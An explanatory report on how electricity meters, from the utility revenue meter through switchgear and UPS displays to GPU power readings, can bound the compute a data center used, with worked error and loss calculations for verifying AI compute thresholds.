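# Metering electricity in data centers, from the utility meter to the GPU, as evidence of compute used

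## How electricity use limits the compute a data center can have done

Data center owners meter electricity to settle utility bills, to avoid overloading circuits, and to track how much energy goes to cooling. The same readings can also be used to estimate the most computing a site can have done, because every calculation uses some energy.

Researchers who work on rules for artificial intelligence are interested in that limit because some proposed rules would apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. For a time, the United States required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The company that runs the data center (the operator) knows what its machines did, but the party that has to check its claims (the verifier) does not. Electricity is appealing to check because every computer needs it and a meter on a cable can measure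 it without access to the operator's software or data.

### Power, energy and FLOP

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. A heater that draws 1,000 watts for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill. A 500-watt heater takes two hours to use as much. Engineers also measure energy in joules. A joule is one watt for one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

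Compute, like electricity, can be measured as a total or as a rate. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. AI training consists mostly of these operations, and the usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so it corresponds to watts, while FLOP corresponds to kilowatt-hours. Because a watt is one joule per second, a chip that performs a given number of FLOP/s per watt performs the same number of FLOP per joule.

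Every chip has a best achievable value of that ratio, its efficiency ceiling. Multiplying the ceiling by the energy that reached the chips gives the most computation that energy could have paid for:

compute (FLOP) ≤ chip energy (joules) × efficiency ceiling (FLOP per joule)

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a simple model to show why electricity use gives an upper limit on compute rather than an exact amount. At any moment, the power draw is P = r × F + P₀, where F is the rate of operations, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power used for anything else, such as leakage in the circuits and idle draw. Over a month, the total energy E equals the average r times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy E₀, so the number of operations is (E − E₀) / r.

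A meter measures only E, the total energy used. The operator has a good deal of control over E₀, the energy not spent on operations, and r, the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance data travels from memory and the chip's voltage. A cautious verifier therefore sets E₀ to zero and r to the lowest value the hardware allows, which gives the largest possible count of operations. One divided by the lowest r is the efficiency ceiling.

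*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the obvious way to estimate the actual number of operations, which is to multiply power at each moment by the operations per joule the chip was achieving at that moment. It also warns that there is no simple way to deduce the operations per joule from outside, because a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. The ceiling can be calculated without knowing this, but it is the same for a chip that spent the month moving data in and out of memory as for one that did arithmetic throughout, provided the two used the same energy.

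### From the grid connection to the chip

The relation requires the energy that reached the chips, but most meters are far from them. Utilities deliver power to large sites at high voltage, and *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on the power swings of training jobs, gives 13.8 kilovolts as the utility interface. Processors run on about one volt. A chain of devices between the two steps the voltage down or splits the current among more cables, and each device loses some energy as heat. Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) describe the conventional chain in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, and Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) give typical losses along it in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*.

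The utility's revenue meter, a sealed meter used for billing, measures the electricity the site draws at its grid connection. A transformer in the site's substation then lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States, or 400 volts in Europe and Asia. The supply then enters the switchgear, cabinets of switches and breakers that divide it among feeders and connect the standby generators. The operator can meter the switchgear's main input and each feeder that leaves it. Distribution wiring and transformers lose 2–3% of the energy that enters the site.

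Cooling usually branches off around the main switchboard. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt (MW) Meta site where each main switchboard carries up to about 3 MW. The planners budgeted 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems, but in summer the mechanical systems have briefly needed more than planned. A meter on such a switchboard measures computing and cooling together, and cooling's share changes with the weather.

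The feeders for the computers lead to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), battery-backed equipment that keeps the computers powered during an outage. The UPS loses 2–4% of the power passing through it. Its front panel normally shows the output power, and facility managers often treat that figure as the IT load, the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw.

From the UPS, power goes to floor-standing power distribution units (PDUs), which split it among rows of racks, often through a busway, a long enclosed set of conductors that each rack taps into. Inside the rack, a smaller PDU works like a heavy-duty power strip. Both kinds of PDU can contain meters. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured an AI server's power at the rack PDU in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*.

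Power supply units in the server or on a shelf in the rack then convert alternating current to direct current, commonly at 48 volts, and lose another 4–6%. Many have their own sensors. Converters on the circuit boards lower the voltage in stages to the roughly one volt that the chips need, losing another 8–12%. Part of the current goes to the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The rest goes to the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI arithmetic, which also report their own power draw.

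Even if cooling plants, fans and ordinary processors used no electricity, the four losses would compound to leave between 77% and 85% of the incoming energy at the chips' supply.

Large operators are moving from this layout toward distribution at around 800 volts of direct current, with one central converter in place of many small ones, because a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts would have to carry about 20,000 amperes. Some designs also replace the central UPS with batteries in each rack. These changes reduce conversion losses, but they can also remove a point where electricity used to be metered.

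### An illustrative site

For example, a site might run 10,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 1,250 servers, eight to a server, for 30 days (720 hours).

| Layer | Average power | Energy over 30 days | What each layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, at 600 W each | 6.0 MW | 4,320 MWh | the GPUs and their own memory |
| Servers, at 7.6 kW each | 9.5 MW | 6,840 MWh | ordinary processors, main memory, network cards, fans, power supply losses |
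| All IT equipment | 10 MW | 7,200 MWh | network switches, storage |
| Whole site | 12 MW | 8,640 MWh | cooling, UPS and distribution losses, lighting |

These are round, assumed numbers, but none is far from what researchers have measured. H100s in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) drew a mean peak of 696 W in a stress test and 72.5 W when idle, so an average of 600 W describes a busy chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a benchmark run that trained a GPT-3 model on 64 eight-GPU servers, which averaged 7.67 kW each, well under the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Latif and colleagues' server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model and 1.86 kW while idle. The assumed site overhead is the least typical figure and is somewhat high for a modern AI facility.

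### Correcting for everything between the meter and the chips

For the same month of work, a perfect meter on the GPUs' supply would register an average of 6 MW, and the utility's meter 12 MW. Multiplying the utility's figure by the efficiency ceiling without adjustment would give a limit on compute twice as high as the GPUs' energy use supports. The limit would still be valid, since the GPUs cannot have used more energy than the site did, but it would leave room for the work of another 10,000 GPUs.

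The standard measure for the first part of the correction is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period. The example site has a PUE of 12/10, or 1.2, so for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses, the site uses another 0.2 for cooling, electrical losses and other overhead.

Dividing site energy by PUE gives IT energy, and multiplying that by the GPUs' share of IT energy gives chip energy. A site drawing 12 MW with a PUE of 1.2 therefore supplies 12 / 1.2 = 10 MW to IT equipment, and if GPUs use 60% of that, they draw 10 × 0.6 = 6 MW. Mughees and colleagues give the same two-step formula and caution against counting losses twice. For example, if the IT meter is downstream of the UPS, the PUE already includes the UPS loss, so subtracting it again would underestimate chip energy.

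The point at which electricity starts to count as IT load is partly a matter of convention. The Better Buildings Solution Center's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017), which draws on an industry scheme with three levels of metering, explains that basic metering measures IT load at the UPS output, so any loss between the UPS and the racks counts as IT. More advanced metering measures at the PDUs or the equipment, and losses before that point count as overhead. If the example site lost 0.2 MW between the UPS and the racks, its PUE would be 1.2 measured at the equipment and about 1.18 measured at the UPS output. Server fans are also hard to classify because they do cooling work, but, as Newkirk and colleagues point out, a meter on the server or rack includes their electricity with that used for computing.

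The correction also varies. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) points out that even when each converter is efficient under a steady load, the efficiency of the whole chain depends on how the load rises and falls. Cooling changes with the season, as at the Meta site.

Uncertainty about PUE matters more to a verifier when the true value may be lower than the declared one. Suppose the operator of the example site declares a PUE of 1.2 and the true value is 1.1. Such a value is realistic, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023. Of the 12 MW at the utility meter, IT equipment would then be drawing 10.9 MW rather than 10, and the difference could power about 120 undeclared eight-GPU servers. An operator hiding compute would therefore gain by overstating overhead, so a verifier who wants a limit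 that holds has to assume the lowest physically plausible overhead.

Metering closer to the chips requires a smaller correction but more meters. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, while measuring individual chips precisely might require redesigning servers to fit a measuring device in front of each of thousands of chips.

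### What a meter covers, how finely it resolves time, and who controls it

Those three properties determine how useful a meter's readings are as evidence, and coverage is the easiest to overlook. People tend to ask how accurate a meter is, which concerns measurement error, the difference between the reading and the power that flowed through the meter. Coverage error is a mismatch between the equipment behind the meter and the equipment the reading is supposed to represent.

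If a meter on the example site's IT feed reads 10.1 MW when 10 MW is flowing, calibration can fix the 1% error. Calibration can't fix an error of coverage, in which the meter measures the wrong set of equipment. For example, if someone connects 50 extra servers to a cable that branches off ahead of a perfectly accurate meter, the meter reads 10 MW while the site's IT equipment draws 10.38 MW. Metering too much equipment only loosens the limit on compute, but metering too little can make the limit false, because the site may have done more compute than the metered electricity allows.

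The electricity use reported for an AI prompt can depend heavily on what is counted, even when no one is hiding anything. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours counting everything, and at 0.10 counting only active AI chips at the most efficient tenth of data centers. Some of that gap comes from picking the most efficient sites, since active chips across the whole fleet used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, 58% of the total. Host processors and memory, idle machines and building overhead used the rest.

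Calculating an upper limit on a month's computing requires only the energy used that month, which two readings of a running total provide. A site that draws 12 MW for 30 days uses the same total energy as one that draws 16 MW for 15 days and 8 MW for the next 15, and only more frequent readings can distinguish them. Much faster readings may also help identify the kind of work. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter needed at least two readings a second to detect the roughly once-a-second cycle in a large training run's power draw.

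Power readings can serve as evidence against an uncooperative operator only if the operator doesn't control the measurement. A GPU's own power reading is taken closest to the computation, but it reaches a verifier through chips and software that the operator runs. The utility's meter belongs to someone else, but it measures only the power that comes through the grid connection. Mughees and colleagues describe how, on 10 July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, data centers there moved about 1.5 gigawatts of demand onto their own backup systems. On the grid this looked like a sudden loss of load, but the computers presumably kept working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and putting the meters in tamper-evident packaging.

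## Utility revenue meters

Readings from a site's revenue meter set only a loose limit on the compute used, but they are useful as evidence because the operator normally doesn't own or maintain the meter.

### From the supply cable to the monthly bill

An ordinary electronic meter can't handle the full voltage and current supplied to a large site. The example site, drawing 12 MW at 13.8 kilovolts, would carry about 500 amperes in each phase. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for high-accuracy meters covers only networks of up to 1,000 volts (IEC, 2020). Utilities therefore install instrument transformers, which produce small, proportional copies of the voltage and current. A voltage transformer connects to the high-voltage line and typically delivers about 120 volts. A current transformer is an iron ring around the cable, wound with many turns of thin wire. The cable's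 current induces a much smaller current in the wire, typically up to 5 amperes.

If both kinds of transformer at the example site have a ratio of 120 to 1, the meter receives 115 volts and about 4.2 amperes and measures 833 watts. The supplier multiplies that by 120 × 120, or 14,400, to get the site's 12 MW. If a technician replaced the current transformers with a 160-to-1 set and nobody updated the multiplier, the bill would show a quarter less energy than the site used, even though every device was working within its accuracy limits.

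Inside the meter, converters sample the voltage and current, typically thousands of times a second. A processor multiplies each voltage sample by the current sample from the same instant, which gives the power at that instant, and adds up the products for the three phases. Multiplying the result by the time between samples gives a small amount of energy, which the meter adds to a running total called the energy register:

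energy ≈ sum of (v₁i₁ + v₂i₂ + v₃i₃) × Δt

Here v and i are the voltage and current in each phase, and Δt is the time between samples.

The order of these steps matters because voltage and current alternate, 60 times a second in North America, and their peaks don't always coincide. When the current lags behind the voltage, their product is negative for part of each cycle, as energy flows back toward the grid. A meter that multiplied the typical voltage by the typical current would not account for this and would overstate the energy. The power factor is the ratio of the power delivered to that product, and it equals one when voltage and current are in step.

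The register only gives a running total, so the meter also stores how much energy the site used in each interval, typically 15 minutes or an hour. At 12 MW, a 15-minute record shows about 3 MWh, and a 30-day month contains 2,880 such records. Suppliers use these records to calculate demand, which the Government of Canada (1986) defined as the rate of supply, generally averaged over a specified interval. Large customers usually pay for both their total energy and their highest demand in the month.

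The interval records also show roughly when the site was busy, but they average out anything shorter than the interval, such as the once-a-second cycle of a large training run.

### Accuracy classes and reference conditions

The American standard for these meters is ANSI C12.1, which the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) publishes under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The current edition, NEMA's *ANSI C12.1-2026* (2026), covers new types of meter and the performance of meters already in service. According to ANSI, the 2022 edition absorbed C12.20, which had been a separate standard for the high-accuracy classes. The 2026 edition made only small changes, and TESCO Metering (2026), a meter-testing company, reports that a major revision is in progress.

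According to *What is metering accuracy?*, a guide from the meter manufacturer Eaton, the class number of a class 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 meter is its maximum error as a percentage of the true value, at full load and a power factor of one. NEMA added class 0.1, the newest, in a 2017 edition of the ANSI standard for electricity meters, according to *NEMA Publishes Revised ANSI Standard for Electricity Meters* (Shepard, 2017).

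Those percentages apply under laboratory conditions. NEMA's *ANSI C12.20-1997* (1997), an early edition of the high-accuracy standard, shows what the conditions were. The laboratory had to be within 3 °C of 23 °C, the voltage within 3% of its rated value, the frequency within 1 hertz of its rated value, and the supply close to a pure sine wave. Laboratories then changed one condition at a time and checked how far the meter's performance moved from its performance under a reference load. These were the limits for a meter rated for up to 20 amperes, the kind a site with current transformers would use:

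| Test in the 1997 edition | Class 0.2 | Class 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Load from 0.25 to 20 amperes | ±0.2% | ±0.5% |
| Load of 0.15 amperes, the lightest in the load test | ±0.4% | ±1.0% |
| Voltage 10% above or below normal | ±0.1% | ±0.2% |
| Frequency 2% above or below normal | ±0.1% | ±0.2% |

NEMA has since simplified some of these tests, so the limits in the 2026 edition may differ. The table still shows why a class 0.2 meter isn't always accurate to within 0.2%. An outdoor meter can operate at light load, at an unusual voltage and in cold weather at the same time, and the resulting errors can add up.

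The nearest international counterpart is IEC 62053-22, which defines classes 0.1 S, 0.2 S and 0.5 S for meters that work through transformers. The S marks a class for use with current transformers that have an accuracy rating from 1% of their nominal current upward, rather than from 5% like ordinary metering transformers. Like much of the American standard, IEC 62053-22 covers type tests, which are done on samples of a meter model. Passing them shows that the design is good enough, but not that a particular installed meter is still accurate. IEC left tampering out of the standard because it judged that published test methods would help potential fraudsters.

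### Light loads and fast-changing loads

Utilities often choose current transformers for the load that a site will eventually have, so a new data center may run for months at a small fraction of their rating. If the example site drew 0.6 MW, its current would be about 4% of a 600-ampere transformer's rating, which is below an ordinary transformer's range. The meter would receive about 0.2 amperes, close to the current at which the 1997 error limit for class 0.2 meters doubled to 0.4%. But 0.4% of 0.6 MW is only 2.4 kW, less than a third of what one eight-GPU server draws. Light loads therefore increase the percentage error, but that error could hide little computing unless the current is so far below the transformer's range that the transformer's error has no stated limit.

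Meter accuracy is harder to assess for fast-changing loads. NEMA's *ANSI C12.1-2022* (2022) has 44 numbered type tests, including six with distorted waveforms, but none of the 44 uses a load that rises and falls rapidly. ANSI's summary of the 2026 changes doesn't mention adding one. A class 0.2 label therefore doesn't directly show how a meter performs on a training cluster whose power swings about once a second.

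The energy total is still likely to be accurate. The supply completes 60 cycles each second and the meter takes many samples in each cycle, so it measures a once-a-second swing as a series of nearly steady loads. If the error is small at both the high and the low level, the error in the total should be small too. An inexpensive test would be to run a recorded training load through a meter and a laboratory reference side by side.

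### Adding the errors of the transformers

The class number on a revenue meter covers only the meter. In *A high accuracy standard for electricity meters*, a paper from the manufacturer Schneider Electric, Irwin also includes the current and voltage transformers, taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors. With 0.15% transformers and a class 0.2 meter, Irwin calculates a total error of 0.292%.

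Transformers with an error limit of 0.3% are also common. With a class 0.2 meter, the combined error is:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47%

If all three devices were at their limits in the same direction, their errors would add up to 0.8%. For the example site, which uses 8,640 MWh in a month, the two error figures come to about 41 MWh and 69 MWh. Those equal average draws of 56 kW and 96 kW over the month, enough to run about 7 or 13 of the site's 1,250 servers at 7.6 kW each, excluding cooling.

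Quadrature gives a realistic estimate of the total error because independent errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction. But a transformer that reads 0.3% low this month will probably do so next month, so collecting more months of data from the same site doesn't average the error away. A verifier who needs a reliable upper limit should use the worst-case figure and treat a reading of 8,640 MWh as up to about 8,710 MWh.

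Transformers also shift the timing of the current and voltage slightly, which causes larger errors when the power factor is low. A relative shift of 0.1 degrees changes the measured power by about 0.3% at a power factor of 0.5 but by only about 0.02% at 0.99. Modern server power supplies keep the power factor close to one, so the shift causes less error in data centers than in factories full of motors. A current transformer also becomes less accurate when its output current has to flow through long or thin wires. NEMA's 2022 edition includes a field check for this, called the burden test.

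Even in the worst case, measurement error at the revenue meter is small compared with the other uncertainties in a compute estimate. It might hide about 13 of the example site's 7.6 kW servers, while the overstated PUE described earlier would hide about 120.

### The supplier's interest in the reading

In most places the electricity supplier or a separate metering company owns the revenue meter, seals it, tests it and bills from it. This gives the reading much of its value as evidence, because the supplier loses money whenever the meter reads low. Irwin calculates that a 0.292% error on a steady 10 MW load is worth about $7,700 a year at three cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, a meter that read 10% low at the example site would cost the supplier about $26,000 a month. An operator who wanted to hide electricity use from a verifier would also have to hide it from the supplier, which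 has a financial reason to look for it.

The electricity supplier keeps billing records even if nobody has planned to check the site's compute, so a verifier can examine months before any dedicated instrument was installed. These records are usually confidential, and the verifier would need the operator's consent or legal authority to see them.

Compliance with the American standards is voluntary, as Lawton and Lawton (2025) stress in *ANSI C12.1 Overview and Intro to Meter Testing*, but Irwin notes that regulators have adopted and enforced the standards as a condition of taking part in electricity markets. Regulators can also require test records. For example, rule text from the Florida Public Service Commission requires utilities to record how many units they tested, the average result and the spread around it.

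Lawton and Lawton describe how a tester checks the meter against a more accurate reference device, whose accuracy traces back through a chain of comparisons to a national laboratory (in the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology). In the field, the tester can supply both the voltage and the current, use the site's voltage with an artificial current, or test the meter on the customer's real load. Testing on the real load would be the most informative at a data center, because it would include the swings and distortions that type tests leave out. It doesn't check the transformers, though, so a verifier would also want the transformers' test results and the billing multiplier.

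### Cooling, tenants and multiple meters

A revenue meter can't separate electricity for computing from electricity for cooling, and correcting for that requires the PUE, which usually comes from the operator. It also can't separate tenants' use in a shared data center, where many companies rent space and the building's owner has the account with the utility. If four tenants share a 12 MW building, the meter reading is the same whether each uses 3 MW or one uses 9 MW and the others use 1 MW each. Measuring each tenant's use requires meters inside the building, which the landlord normally runs.

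One operator can also have several meters, because a large campus can have more than one connection to the grid and a company can divide a training run among several campuses. A verifier with an accurate bill for only one connection knows only part of the electricity used, so a complete list of connections matters as much as the accuracy of any one meter.

### Electricity generated or stored on site

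On-site generation is a more serious gap because it can make the calculated limit on compute too low. Suppose the example site drew 8 MW from the grid and 4 MW from its own gas turbines. The revenue meter would record 5,760 MWh for the month and miss the 2,880 MWh from the turbines, which is a third of the electricity the site used and more than 40 times the worst-case measurement error.

The AI company xAI powered its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with on-site gas turbines after it opened in 2024. Electricity from turbines like these reaches the servers without passing through the supplier's meter at the grid connection.

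Two other meters can record such a supply. Generators normally have a meter that measures their electrical output directly, but it usually belongs to the operator or to the company that leases out the turbines. The gas supplier also has a revenue meter on the fuel. Small gas turbines turn roughly 30–40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so a verifier could calculate an upper limit by assuming 40%. If the gas meter recorded 9,000 MWh of fuel in a month, the turbines could have generated at most about 3,600 MWh. This estimate is much less precise than an electricity meter's reading, but it relies on a meter run by another party with a financial interest in accuracy. More efficient generators would require a higher assumed percentage, and diesel deliveries, solar panels and fuel cells would need their own records.

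If a data center connects to a power station on the station's side of the grid meter, that meter measures only the electricity the station sends to the grid after supplying the data center. The verifier then needs the station's total output or a separate meter on the line to the data center.

Batteries are less of a problem for a monthly total because they have to be charged. A 10 MWh battery that was full at the start of the month and empty at the end would add 10 MWh to the example site's 8,640 MWh, or about 0.1%. A battery can change the interval records much more by charging at quiet times and discharging at busy ones, so those records may not show when the computing happened.

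### What grid operators now require from large loads

Grid operators have begun to want much faster measurements of data centers because they are concerned that a large load might suddenly disconnect, as the Northern Virginia data centers did in 2024, or change its power draw quickly enough to disturb the grid. ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, includes monitoring among the performance requirements to set for large loads, and covers the quality and resolution of the data and who can access it (ESIG 2026).

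The most detailed rules come from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid. In ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024), staff explained that ordinary control-room data, with a value every 4 to 10 seconds, was too coarse to show what happened in a disturbance. ERCOT's *Disturbance Monitoring and System Protection* (2026), part of its operating rules dated 1 August 2026, lets it require fast recorders at any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, or where a load has changed by at least 20 MW immediately after a fault. The utility that connects the site must ensure the recorders are installed, normally within 18 months of ERCOT's request.

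These recorders sample the voltage and current of each phase at least 16 times per cycle of the supply, or 960 times a second. GPS clocks keep their timestamps within 2 milliseconds of standard time. The rules are still coming into effect. Another part, which requires equipment owners to have at least half of the newly required recorders in place, took effect on 1 August, according to ERCOT's notice to market participants, *Partial Implementation Details of NOGRR255, High Resolution Data Requirements* (2026).

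The recorders do not replace the energy register. ERCOT lets owners record either continuously or only when something triggers the device, such as a drop in voltage below 85% of normal. A triggered record has to last only about a second. A record that short might capture a few cycles of a data center's power draw, but it couldn't show the site's energy use for the month.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid in the rest of the continent. In May 2026 it sent transmission companies and grid operators an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, after finding that most had no adequate procedures for computational loads. The alert calls on transmission owners to install recorders at computing sites, or get access to existing ones, that record continuously at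 a lower resolution and also record at a higher resolution when triggered. The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the alert doesn't oblige them to install anything.

NERC also wants grid planners to collect information about each site, including the share of its load that is IT equipment at different levels of use, its on-site generation and batteries, and whether it does AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary storage. It wants a new review when a site converts from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Operators declare most of this information themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a meter reading. A verifier could still compare it with what the operator told them, and the operator would have to explain any difference, such as two different figures for on-site generation.

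Binding requirements may follow, as NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) sets December 2026 as the target for its board to adopt a reliability standard. NERC also plans to register the owners of computing loads of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and contain more than 1 MW of IT equipment. The 12 MW example site would fall below both NERC's 20 MW threshold and ERCOT's threshold, so its revenue meter might remain the only instrument outside the operator's control.

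## Substation, switchgear and UPS meters

Many devices between a large data center's revenue meter and its computer rooms can report power. The operator usually owns them and installed most for other purposes, such as clearing faults or protecting the servers from outages. Some are as accurate as a revenue meter, and others may be wrong by about 5%.

### Meters for feeders, power quality and faults

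A site that takes power at high voltage may own its substation. Greenergy Data Centers in Estonia has one that connects to the grid at 110 kilovolts, and a Siemens case study describes software that monitors power at the substation, in the low-voltage switchgear and at the UPSs. Operators put ordinary power meters on a substation's output and on feeders to measure the load on each cable and to divide costs among buildings or tenants. The Better Buildings Solution Center's guide, distributed by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives an accuracy of 0.2–0.5% for permanent solid-state meters. Instrument transformers add further error, as they do at the utility's meter.

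Power-quality meters record disturbances too brief for an energy meter to show. Most utilities log only outages longer than one to five minutes, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical, but a much shorter voltage dip can shut down a server. Rectifiers, the circuits that turn alternating current into direct current, also distort the current, which Siemens says can trip a circuit breaker even when nothing is overloaded. The power-quality meter in Socomec's *Master the monitoring of your data centre* (2026) usually goes in the low-voltage switchgear and time-stamps each event. It also measures energy to class 0.2 S, so a verifier could get a reading of nearly billing quality from inside the site. Schneider Electric's *Taking a Close Look at Crucial But Unsung Devices* notes that these meters are large and relatively expensive, and that interpreting their data takes a skilled engineer.

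A protective relay measures current and voltage so that it can trip a breaker during a fault. Fault current may be 20 times normal, so the relay needs a current transformer that still works at that level. Such transformers are less accurate at ordinary loads. Common protection classes allow an error of 1% or 3% at rated current, compared with 0.3% for a typical metering transformer, so a relay's power readings can be inaccurate even if its electronics are excellent.

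Low-voltage breakers have a trip unit, a small controller that opens the breaker when the current is too high. Many trip units now measure energy as well. ABB's *Data center energy efficiency* lists the company's trip units as class 1, or accurate to about 1%, under IEC 61557-12, the IEC (2018) standard for power meters on systems of up to 1,000 volts. Schneider Electric explains that the standard covers devices with either built-in or external sensors. If the sensors are built in, the trip unit's class includes their error. A class 0.5 meter with separate 0.5% current transformers could also be off by about 1% in the worst case.

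### UPS displays

In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was considering whether to require an energy meter in any UPS that earned its ENERGY STAR efficiency label, and the industry disagreed about how accurate existing UPS readings were. Spitaels (2011), in *ENERGY STAR for UPS*, argued against the requirement on behalf of the manufacturer APC. Spitaels said that a UPS measures only what it needs to run and protect itself, so typical errors were 1–2% for voltage, 2–5% for current and about 5% for power, even above a tenth of full load.

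The 7x24 Exchange, an association for people who run data centers, wanted UPSs to have revenue-grade meters. Its vice president, Schirmacher (2011), wrote in *Comments and Response to Issues Discussed at August 8th, 2011 UPS EnergyStar* that most operators already used UPS displays to report IT load. Schirmacher also repeated a manufacturer's remark that the output reading is sometimes higher than the input reading, which would mean an efficiency above 100%. Since UPSs usually lose at least 3%, Schirmacher inferred that errors of 4–5% were not uncommon.

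To encourage metering, the EPA's ENERGY STAR criteria (2012) allowed a large UPS to be one percentage point less efficient if it came with an energy meter. A built-in meter could be wrong by up to 5%, and outside certifiers did not check the meters. An EPA presentation described the accuracy as "enough to determine trend". Version 2.0 of the criteria, in effect since January 2019, has no metering incentive.

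The 2017 Better Buildings guide puts UPS and PDU meters within a few percent of the true value and utility meters within 1%. If the example site's UPSs deliver 10.2 MW, a 3% error is about 300 kW, enough to power 40 of its servers, and a 5% error is enough for 67. The worst-case error at the revenue meter was enough for 13. These UPS figures all come from manufacturers' statements, specification limits or rules of thumb, not tests of installed equipment. A verifier without calibration records for a particular UPS should therefore allow for a 5% error.

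Many displays also show only power, in kilowatts, with no running total of energy. The guide describes operators who read the display weekly or monthly and multiply by the hours in the period. That works for a steady load, but the example site would draw about 3 MW with its servers idle. One reading during a pause in training would give 2,160 MWh for a month in which the UPSs delivered 7,344 MWh. An operator could therefore skew the estimate by choosing when to take the reading.

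A UPS also has a bypass, a path that carries power around its converters during a failure or maintenance. Spitaels warned that the UPS may not measure its output in that mode. Schirmacher thought this hardly mattered, because bypass lasts perhaps 8 hours a year for a single unit and 16 for a larger system, or 0.09% and 0.18% of the time. Operators also avoid bypass because it leaves the servers unprotected.

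That estimate is reasonable for an honest operator. But an operator could leave a UPS in bypass for a month, and some UPSs have an energy-saving mode that routinely feeds the load through the bypass. Schirmacher's remedy of placing the sensors after the point where the two paths join works in either case.

NEMA's *Technical Considerations for Electricity Metering in Data Center Applications* (JS 80068-2025), published on 9 February 2026, gives developers and engineers technical specifications to consider when they choose meters and submeters for a data center. The 19-page guide is only advice, so a verifier can't assume that a new site follows it.

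### Three places to read the IT load

The Green Grid, an industry group that works on data center efficiency, devised the three metering levels that the guide uses to define where the IT load begins. The levels also differ in how the site collects the readings. The last column shows what perfect meters might read at the example site.

| Level | Where the meter reads IT load | How the site collects readings | Losses that count as IT | Reading |
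|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | UPS output | mostly by hand, at least monthly | PDU transformers and all wiring after the UPS | 10.2 MW |
| 2, intermediate | PDU output | partly automatic | wiring between the PDUs and the racks | 10.05 MW |
| 3, advanced | input of the IT equipment | automatic and continuous | none | 10 MW |

Level 1 gives the loosest bound, but only by 2%, which is less than the UPS meter's likely error. It also needs the fewest meters. The European Union chose it for the annual reports it requires from data centers under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The annexes, in the Council of the EU's document register, require operators to add up the energy at every UPS that feeds IT equipment.

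Some sites have no central UPS, or have one that doesn't power all the IT equipment. For these sites, the guide recommends metering the input to the PDUs or the panels that feed them. A verifier who reads only the UPS meters at such a site could miss whole rows of servers.

### Assuming a loss where there is no meter

The guide also has formulas for sites that lack some of the meters. They assume that electrical distribution loses 10% of the energy before the UPS output. That assumption is acceptable for a rough PUE, but it can make a calculated upper limit on compute too low.

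Suppose the example site has no working meter at its UPSs. The utility's meter reads 12 MW, and submeters on cooling and lighting read 1.3 MW between them. The other 10.7 MW supplies the IT load and the losses in transformers, wiring and UPSs. With a 10% loss, the estimate at the UPS output is:

10.7 MW × (1 − 0.10) = 9.63 MW

The site loses only about 5%, so the true figure is 10.2 MW. The estimate is 0.57 MW too low, which is the power of about 75 servers. The guide also defines the loss inconsistently. Its text describes the loss as 10% of the energy at the UPS output, but its formulas divide the output by 0.9, which makes the loss 10% of the input. The text's definition gives 9.73 MW, which is too low by the power of about 62 servers.

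As with PUE, the safe assumption is the smallest plausible loss. At the low end of the typical figures from Mughees and colleagues, distribution and the UPS together lose about 4%, which gives an upper limit of 10.27 MW for the UPS output, slightly above the true value. With a meter at the UPS input, losses would have to be assumed over less of the power path. The guide adds only 3% for the part upstream of such a meter.

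### Separating out cooling and including on-site power

These meters are useful mainly because the verifier no longer has to trust a declared PUE. An overstated PUE could hide about 120 servers at the example site. A 5% error in a UPS meter could hide 67, and the worst-case error of 0.8% for a class 0.2 power-quality meter with ordinary metering transformers could hide about 11.

These meters can separate computing from other loads only as well as the wiring does. Where one switchboard feeds both computers and cooling, as at the Meta site, the operator needs a meter on each outgoing feeder. Some sites also run lights or air handlers from the UPS to keep them going in an outage. Spitaels noted that operators then have to meter those loads separately and subtract them. Subtracting too much would make the upper limit on compute too low, so a verifier should accept a subtraction only if a meter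 supports it.

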